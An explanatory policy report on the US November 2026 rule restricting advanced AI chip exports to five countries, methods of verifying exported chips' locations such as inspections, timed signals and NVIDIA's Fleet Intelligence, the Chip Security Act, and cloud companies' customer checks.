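The second main part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This applies whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. South Africa, which was reportedly in an earlier draft, is not on the list.

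BIS chose the five because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The South-East Asian countries are an understandable choice because most of the known smuggling and renting in developing countries took place in that region. Brazil is more surprising, because none of the best-known cases involves it.

BIS will also decide these applications case by case. It will consider US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and whether its government cooperates on enforcement. A company in Jakarta could therefore lose an order because of something the Indonesian government failed to do. The Commerce Department can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The department has also threatened import restrictions against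 countries that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA reports.

The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Most shipments there still need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. Shipments need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of pre-approved companies. Those companies must still obey the worldwide control on serving restricted customers. With the five additions, suppliers now need licences for about 45 countries.

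The rule also affects chip designers. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip isn't meant for data centres if its designer is in a restricted country or one of the five. Without this limit, Chinese firms could design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. But a start-up in Malaysia or Brazil with an advanced design may also need BIS's approval before a foundry can treat its chip as uncontrolled.

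### Why hyperscalers gain an advantage

Suppliers don't need one of the new destination licences if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, they send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

Suppose Microsoft and the Malaysian company YTL each order 5,000 B200s for neighbouring buildings in Johor. Microsoft's supplier can ship the chips straight away and report them afterwards. YTL's supplier has to apply for a licence, which BIS may refuse. Even if BIS grants it, YTL has to pay for an empty building while it waits and may lose customers who need computing power now.

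YTL could avoid the problem by renting the building to Microsoft. Microsoft would then be the recipient of the chips, so the exemption should apply. CSIS had expected many local developers to do this under the Diffusion Rule. It is a poor result for a government that wanted a domestic cloud company.

This advantage is limited because American companies are exempt only from the destination licences. The worldwide control still applies to data centres they run, so Oracle would need a licence to rent ByteDance 5,000 B200s in Malaysia, just as a Malaysian company would. President Trump has also spoken about restricting the data centres that American companies operate abroad, but it is unclear what policy he has in mind.

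Local companies are in a better position outside the five countries and the others where licences were already needed. Cassava can order GPUs for South Africa, Nigeria or Kenya under the same rules as Microsoft. Both have to check who their customers are, but a hyperscaler already has the lawyers and systems to do this, while a small cloud company may have to start from nothing.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

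The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Because BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was none of these, some members of Congress proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, including through cloud services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's passage in the House of Representatives partly to a perceived gap in the agency's powers.

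The bill hasn't become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale points out that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law. A company that challenged the rule could ask why BIS wanted new powers if it already had them.

The government answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and section 744.24 follows that model by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. If a supplier ships 1,000 H100s to a data centre knowing that they will serve a Chinese company, the shipment is an export that BIS can control. For chips already abroad, the government can point out that a change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

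This argument is fairly strong for new shipments. It is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, because neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may matter more to these operators than the legal question, because an operator that wins in court still needs American chips for its next data centre.

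### The first effects

In the earliest reported response to the rule, NVIDIA told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times story from 26 November. This went further than the rule requires, since the rule allows shipments with a licence and gave goods already in transit 30 days to arrive. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary and whether it includes orders from American hyperscalers, which don't need the licences.

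The evidence for the halt comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. NVIDIA declined to comment, and a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*, attributes the news to the Financial Times report. But a temporary halt would make sense for a company that doesn't yet know how to get licences and is already under investigation by Congress.

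An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. Some of the confusion may come from mixing up the two licences. An operator in Malaysia needs the 90-day licence only if it already provides a significant amount of computing power to restricted-country companies. But unless the operator is American-owned, its supplier needs a destination licence for any new advanced chips, even if all the operator's customers are Malaysian.

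Lenders have also reacted to the rule. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance. Some of its bankers have reportedly stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal. If it does, the rule will have stopped a large rental before BIS has decided on any application for it.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to follow the American rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also wanted the United States to clarify how the licences work and what the rule means for companies that provide data-centre services to others. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government will notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially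 explains the requirements.

A week later, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the likely damage in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He said the hyperscalers in Malaysia were mostly Western companies that use the capacity themselves. This fits poorly with the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

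CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in South-East Asia. In its worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The loss would be small for an economy growing at about 5 percent a year, but most of it would fall on the data-centre companies and their lenders.

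The Malaysian government lacks the information to make a better estimate. Johari acknowledged in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that his ministry had no details of the data centres' customers in China. Malaysia plans to make operators disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import, counting only GPUs under American export controls. The government doesn't expect to put its data-centre bill before parliament until 2027, and the 90-day period for existing operators ends in February.

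## How can anyone check where exported chips are?

A seller knows where it sent a chip, but often doesn't know where the chip is a year later. Officials can follow the paperwork, visit the data centre or ask the owner to send in particular chips for inspection. They could also measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, which limits how far away it can be. NVIDIA already has software that estimates location this way. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips.

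### Sales records and serial numbers

The simplest check is to pick some chips at random and trace their serial numbers through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of this method as low. A chip may pass from NVIDIA to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and then the customer. There are a few big distributors but many small resellers, and any of them could forge a document. If a reseller is foreign, American officials may need its government's help to see its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

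Even honest records have gaps. BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it still has. The general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventories. Data centres that BIS had approved in advance had to keep them and report twice a year, but Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule abolished that scheme. BIS would not even have a licence application for the 1,000 H100s near Nairobi, as long as no company from a restricted country used them, so it would have to rely on the sellers' and the Irish owner's records.

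### Visits by American officials

BIS officials make visits called end-use checks, some before BIS approves a sale but most after the goods have arrived. In the 2025 financial year BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. These checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, so only some of them can have involved AI chips.

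Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives the number of officers as 25, which works out at about 65 checks each a year. A bill reproduced on Congress.wiki lists only 11 officers in 2025 and says dozens of countries have none assigned. The Trump administration wants to add 40 officers and raise BIS's budget from $235 million in 2026 to $450 million in 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Even then, one officer would often cover several countries.

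The Commerce Department's inspector general reported that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). In a separate audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus, it found weaknesses in how BIS chooses high-risk shipments, records the results of checks and penalises violators.

An inspector at a large site can't examine every chip, but a random sample works well. Suppose a company should have 1,000 GPUs and has secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers and asks to see those chips has about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The formula is:

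chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (share of chips still there)^(number checked)

If the company has sold only 10 chips, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch bulk smuggling but miss small thefts. It also requires a correct list of the chips that should be there and genuine labels on the chips.

Fake labels could mislead inspectors. In the Super Micro case of March 2026, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm their guides' identities, look for tampering with the stickers and check that the machines run. A genuine chip's identity can also be verified electronically once it is switched on.

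Even an accurate count can soon go out of date. In the autumn of 2026 Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, but chips that were in Johor on the day of a visit can be elsewhere a week later.

Video inspections are cheaper and can happen more often. An employee walks through the data centre with a camera while the inspector gives directions from abroad. Because AI can now produce convincing live video, the inspector has to make unexpected requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective.

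### Asking for chips back

Officials could also ask owners to send chips to them for inspection. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country. It makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out, because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. Requiring owners to use an established courier would help, because the courier's records show where it collected the parcel. BIS would also need a register of chips and their owners, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

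Avellar and Grunewald expect this to be a small burden because data centres already replace chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The comparison works better for large companies than for small ones, because BIS would need to request about 30 chips whether the owner had 1,000 or 100,000 to have a 96 percent chance of noticing that a tenth were missing. Sending in 30 chips would hardly affect the larger company, but for a local cloud company with 1,000 chips it is 3 percent of the fleet, more than six times what it would normally replace in a year. BIS could lend replacements, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, but it would have to keep some within reach of Nairobi as well as Singapore.

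### How a timed signal limits a chip's location

Nothing can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly can't be far away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared several ways of locating chips and found methods based on this delay the most promising. GPS is less suitable because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and people can fake them. A timed check has four steps:

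1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number, known as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip answered. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The landmark converts the time the exchange took into a maximum distance.

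The conversion uses the speed of light in fibre-optic cable and halves the time, because the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment takes time to pass signals on. The chip also needs time to sign its reply, and every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. These delays enlarge the area where the chip could be but don't exclude its true location.

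The table shows what different replies would reveal to a landmark in Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby Indonesian islands |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Also Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Also Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away |
| 200 milliseconds | 20,000 km | Almost anywhere on Earth |

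A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a signal from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. But reply times can hardly distinguish Johor from Singapore. YTL's data centre in Kulai, Johor, is only about 50 kilometres from central Singapore, which adds half a millisecond to the round trip. Slow network equipment could easily add as much to a reply from inside Singapore. The distinction matters legally because moving chips between Johor and Singapore is a re-export that usually needs an American licence. Officials would still have to depend on customs records and inspections to check whether chips had crossed that border.

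Inspectors need more precise timing to rule out a nearby country than a distant one. If the chips near Nairobi answered a landmark in Johannesburg in 60 milliseconds, they would be within 6,000 kilometres of it. All of China is more than 8,000 kilometres from Johannesburg, so even this slow reply would rule it out. It would not rule out Somalia or South Sudan, which border Kenya and are also under a US arms embargo. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark in well under 2 milliseconds to rule China out.

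Using several landmarks gives a smaller area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that estimates the most likely location from each landmark's past measurements. This can be more precise than the circles, but it depends on the network behaving as it did before.

### Tests and weak points

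Researchers have already built a simple version that works on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also reports a small test of how well timing can locate a rented GPU. The test compared round-trip times with the GPU's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones. That is encouraging for ruling out distant countries, but a test with one true site can't show how often the method would fail elsewhere. The test used probes at registered locations as reference points, and one of the 169 that responded returned a time that was physically impossible for its location, probably because the location had been registered wrongly. An export control would need more reliable reference points.

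If smugglers slow the reply, the chip only looks further away. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the possible area could grow to cover the whole world, which would itself be suspicious. Speeding up the reply is more useful to smugglers, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre-optic lines could make a chip look closer than it is. This can fool a method that assumes ordinary internet delays, but not the calculation above, which already assumes a perfect cable. Radio links, however, can carry signals at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres.

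The chip's secret key is a more serious weak point. If someone copied it, a computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting the key from inside the chip takes very specialised equipment, but a smuggler with chips worth millions of dollars might decide to try. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead, but researchers have tested this only on a small scale. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the results.

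Timed signals can't find a chip that isn't running, such as one in a warehouse, a lorry or an unopened box, and a lot of smuggling takes place before anyone installs the chips. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur airport would not have responded. A missing response is informative only if inspectors know that a particular chip should have been running by a certain date, so they still need the sales records.

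The system would be cheap for what it does. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chips' software at under $1 million and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, though these figures come from the think tank that proposed the system and also published their paper. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Landmarks are ordinary servers, so a country can have one without a large cloud region. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and want it to be the first of several checks, followed by a visit if a chip's response is strange or missing.

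### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its own monitoring software in December 2025 and released it to all its data-centre customers in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on each server. NVIDIA says the program reports the GPUs' power use, temperature, utilisation and errors. The service is free, and outsiders can read the program's source code to see what it collects.

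NVIDIA's software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Most of the software's functions help companies run their data centres, and location is a by-product. An NVIDIA official said the estimates would be about as accurate as those of other internet services. That should be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but NVIDIA has not given the margin of error in kilometres.

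Fleet Intelligence can also confirm electronically that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The software can monitor H100s and H200s, which feature in the largest smuggling allegations, but can't confirm their identity in this way. In 2025, NVIDIA was considering whether to extend the location feature to older chips.

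NVIDIA originally presented the software as optional. At the start of November 2026 it was still optional for everyone except companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners. NVIDIA also didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, the company made the software compulsory for all "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, so Cassava's GPU business probably counts as one.

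TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that customers will use the software to show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA will also visit sites after delivery. It hasn't said how it will punish companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA also hasn't given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify location during an inspection.

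More than 100,000 GPUs now use Fleet Intelligence, but a dishonest company could install the program on only some of its servers. To detect this, NVIDIA would have to compare the chips that report in with the chips it sold, which is difficult if a server maker and two resellers handled the sale.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported.

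People often describe the Act as a law that would make chips report their location, but a company could comply without any tracking software. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version for the annual defence bill in June. It would let the Commerce Department accept any of these methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the data centre
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
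- timed signals from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chips.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft might only have to sign a statement for a data centre in Johor, while YTL next door might have to accept inspections or timed signals. That would add to the advantage that American companies already have under the November rule.

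The deadlines in the June version run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department has to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Recommend methods to Congress |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a method for exported chips |
| 2 years | Report on whether stronger methods are needed, then repeat this every year for three years |

If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to do anything until December 2027. Commerce could take up to two years after its first assessment to require stronger methods, so those might not arrive until the end of 2030. The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, so the H100s already near Nairobi would apparently be exempt until their owner moved or sold them.

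In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the timetable as slow compared with the original bill, which gave Commerce only 180 days to introduce the first requirement. She also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". She says inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, or else owners can move evidence out of the building first. She is right that the text allows predictable visits, though it doesn't stop Commerce from requiring surprise ones.

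The wording also became weaker between March and June. In the committee's version that Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. In the June version, the rule "may" include this requirement. Without it, a company could have a good tracking system and not report the results to anyone.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, recalls NVIDIA's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not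 respond to a request to confirm his account.

The objection doesn't depend on whether Foster remembers the conversation correctly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, cites NVIDIA's public statement that the software is "technically feasible to develop". NVIDIA has since released Fleet Intelligence, and companies can use inventories instead of signals to check locations. The industry's doubts are more reasonable if they are about whether a determined smuggler could defeat the system, which nobody has tested on a large scale.

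By early December the Act was likely to become law as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard. Her sources said that negotiators had made "minimal changes" to the Act and two related bills. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both houses still had to vote, so the methods and deadlines above could still change.

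### Could the United States switch the chips off?

Location checks could be combined with geofencing, which makes a chip stop working if it is in the wrong country. A "kill switch" would let someone disable a chip remotely wherever it was. AI Frontiers suggests that geofencing could help BIS, which has too few staff to pursue every smuggled chip, but that making it secure might require more extensive changes to the chips.

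China raised the issue publicly in 2025, when its cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, meaning hidden ways around a chip's security. A statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) alleged that the chips had location tracking and remote shutdown functions. NVIDIA denied it. The company also opposes adding such functions because hackers could use them, and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Supporters of location checks reply that iPhone owners can already locate and disable a stolen phone remotely. With chips, however, a foreign government or company would control the switch instead of the owner.

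NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence has no kill switch. Its program can read information from a server but can't change any settings, and outside experts can check this in the published code. The June version of the Chip Security Act also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing. It doesn't ban either one, because it leaves the government's other enforcement powers unchanged. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would check the licence before the chip could connect. If a government could refuse to renew these licences, it could use them much like an off switch.

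Governments in developing countries have good reason to care whether exported chips can be shut off remotely. A remote switch would remove one of the main advantages of owning chips instead of renting them, and a hospital in Nairobi could lose its computing power because of a dispute with Washington or a database error. NVIDIA's chips don't appear to have such a switch, but the fear of one could make governments refuse even a simple location check. It would help if the final law clearly prohibited remote shut-off.

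### What checks would mean for a local cloud company

Timed signals should have a low direct cost for a company in a developing country, since chip makers would pay for the software and landmarks. Inspections are more expensive because staff have to prepare documents and accompany visitors, which takes nearly as much work for 400 chips as for 4,000. A small company would probably prefer signals if its connection is good enough.

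A slow or congested network can make an honest company look suspicious. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that congestion could cause a considerable number of false alarms. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply solves much of this problem, but it doesn't help if every route is slow. A round trip through a high-orbit satellite takes almost half a second, so by the formula above the chip could be anywhere on Earth. Large data centres normally have fibre-optic connections, but someone can cut a cable. The June version of the Act would let the rules give companies a reasonable time to fix a failed check before reporting it.

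A timed signal shows roughly where a chip is, but reveals nothing about the data on it and very little about the company's business. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an even more private version for future hardware, in which the device measures its own location and proves only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy the GPUs are. NVIDIA could use those readings to work out how well a local cloud company is doing, which is awkward if the company is also negotiating prices with it. A defence ministry may refuse to connect its servers to any outside network, and would then need inspections. The Act would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries with strict data laws.

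*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that location checks could also help cloud users confirm that a provider processes their data where the law requires. A Kenyan hospital could use one to make sure that its patients' records were on a machine in or near Kenya, though the check would need a landmark close by.

The largest benefit of location checks could be easier access to chips. AI Frontiers argues that they could reassure American officials about selling to "swing states", which have good relations with both the United States and China. The June version of the Act asks Commerce to consider more flexible export controls for chips with a security mechanism. That matters most in the developing countries covered by the new destination licences. A company in Jakarta that can show where all its chips are should have a stronger case for buying more. But so far BIS hasn't promised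 a faster decision or a better chance of approval in return for such evidence.

A location check also gives BIS only part of the information it wants, because the November rule is about who uses the chips over a network. If Oracle had gone ahead and rented 100,000 chips in South-East Asia to Tencent, all of them could have passed a location check.

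## Who can see what the chips are used for?

Cloud operators know the most about who uses an AI chip because they open the accounts and send the bills. Chip makers, landlords and host governments mostly have to ask them. The table shows what each party can normally observe.

| Party | What it can normally observe | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The first buyer and each chip's serial number; also rough location, power use and how busy the chip is, if the owner shares data from software such as Fleet Intelligence | Who rents the chip, and for what |
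| Colocation landlord | The tenant's name, the space and electricity it uses, and who enters the building | The tenant's customers and what the servers compute |
| Cloud operator | The customer's name, payment details and internet addresses; how many chips it rents and for how long; power use and the volume and timing of network traffic | The customer's code and data, and sometimes who is behind the customer |
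| Host government | Company registrations, customs declarations, permits and electricity records, plus whatever the law lets it demand or inspect | The users, unless operators have to report them |

According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba in a YTL data centre in Johor. If that is right, YTL had a lease with Speedmatrix and could measure its electricity use, and NVIDIA could look up who had bought the servers, but neither would have found Alibaba's name that way. The name would have been in Speedmatrix's contracts and customer accounts.

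### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use what cloud companies know about their customers to regulate AI, much as they use banks to regulate payments. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments, so the government doesn't have to watch every account itself. Cloud companies would have similar duties for customers who train or run the most advanced AI models.

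Under the proposal, cloud companies would protect models and data from theft, record who used how much computing power, check that customers' activities match what they have declared, and restrict customers who break the rules. A company could, for example, refuse to start a very large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the government.

Heim and colleagues see this as more precise than an export ban, because a cloud company can limit one customer's access and restore it later. It should also affect few people, since hardly any customers rent enough chips to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that this takes around 60,000 H100s working at 34 percent of their top speed. Using the H100's usual 16-bit top speed gives a figure closer to 38,000.

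The American rule of November 2026, which makes chip sellers find out how data centres check their customers, has a much lower threshold of 758 H100s, about a fiftieth of 38,000. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies adopt "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which can involve commissioning an intelligence report on a risky customer's real owners. Such a report is a small expense when the customer rents 38,000 chips, but it could be a serious one for a local cloud company with a dozen customers renting several hundred each.

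The proposal also depends on the cloud company wanting to know the answer. A company that gets most of its income from one customer has a good reason not to look closely at who owns that customer, and a company that is part of a smuggling network would keep false records. Banks have the same conflict of interest, which is why governments supervise and fine them. A host government that relied on cloud companies would also need a way to check their records.

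### What an operator can infer without reading anyone's data

The easiest thing to work out is how much computing a customer could have done. The operator already has the figures for billing:

most operations possible = number of chips × top speed of one chip × seconds rented

Suppose the Vietnamese start-up rents 800 of the H100s near Nairobi for 90 days. At about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, the chips could perform at most 6 × 10^24 operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The operator can therefore be sure that the start-up did not carry out a training run of 10^26 operations on those machines. It can't rule out a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

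This is only an upper limit, because the customer may have left the chips idle or divided them among many small jobs. The operator can get a closer estimate from the chips' built-in counters, which record the instructions they carry out. If the operator has no access to those, it can use electricity consumption or the traffic between servers, though neither is exactly proportional to the amount of computing.

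It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips were doing. A large training run normally keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks. They exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A chatbot has to receive questions and send answers, and its workload should rise and fall with the number of people using it. In six interviews, cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that the industry often collects this kind of information already, to run its services more efficiently.

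One research group tested whether software could recognise jobs from such measurements, using data on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Recognising a type of model is also different from determining whether a customer is training or running it.

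Even 95 percent accuracy may not be good enough. If an operator examined 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were training runs that it had to report, a 5 percent error rate would produce about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what their jobs are for, comparing the declarations with the measurements and following up the doubtful cases. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect test, though each follow-up takes staff time and may annoy an honest customer.

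The American exemption for recommender systems would be a difficult case for these methods. Ranking videos and running a chatbot could look different in the traffic data, but a customer that wanted to disguise a chatbot as a recommender system could change how the chatbot ran. Heim and colleagues expect that such disguises would usually make the work slower, but some customers might accept that.

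An operator can't tell what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities, without seeing the code or data. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which might eventually let the customer prove one fact about a job, such as which data set it used, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial data centres.

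### Resellers and split workloads

An operator knows how many chips a customer rents much more reliably than it knows who the customer is. The operator assigns the chips, so customers can hardly falsify the number. But they can hide their identity by giving a false name, paying through another company or logging in through a server in a third country.

The simplest way to hide who is using the chips is to rent them through a reseller. If the South African operator near Nairobi rents all 1,000 H100s to a broker in Singapore, the operator has one customer, but the broker may have 20 of its own, and one of those may also be a reseller. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes who signed the contract from who ultimately benefits from the computing. The operator can require the broker to name its customers, but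 the broker may fear that the operator will then approach them directly.

A developer could avoid a reporting threshold by training a model on one company's chips until the run neared the threshold, then saving the half-finished model and continuing at a competitor's data centre. Some bank customers similarly split a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators record how fast a customer uses computing power as well as how much they use in total, because a customer renting 40,000 chips for three weeks is worth asking about even if the training run is still below the threshold.

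The American threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, which leaves a similar gap. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators, 2,800 in total, without any of the operators needing a licence. Combining the chips for a single training run would be slow and might make the sites count as linked, but the company could still use them to train four smaller models or to serve its own customers.

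No operator could discover this from its own records. A regulator could, if all operators reported their large customers in the same format. But the regulator would then hold a list of how much computing power each large customer rents and from which operator, which competitors and foreign spies would want.

### The American proposal of 2024

The US government came close to imposing customer checks on its own cloud companies. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under two presidential orders, signed by Donald Trump in January 2021 and Joe Biden in October 2023. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to set up a "Customer Identification Program" and verify the identity of foreigners who opened or held accounts (Justia, 2024).

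Besides keeping chips from China, BIS wanted to stop foreign hackers who, according to JD Supra's account of its concerns, were renting American servers to steal secrets and threaten important infrastructure, and might use large computing clusters to train AI models for the same purposes. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed identification programmes, which would have dealt with at least part of the reseller problem.

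Heim and colleagues supported customer checks for the largest users but noted criticism of the much broader requirement to identify every foreign customer. Critics thought it would invade privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive while doing little to stop hackers. A Kenyan developer renting one GPU for an afternoon would have had to prove who she was, although she could not have trained a dangerous model with it.

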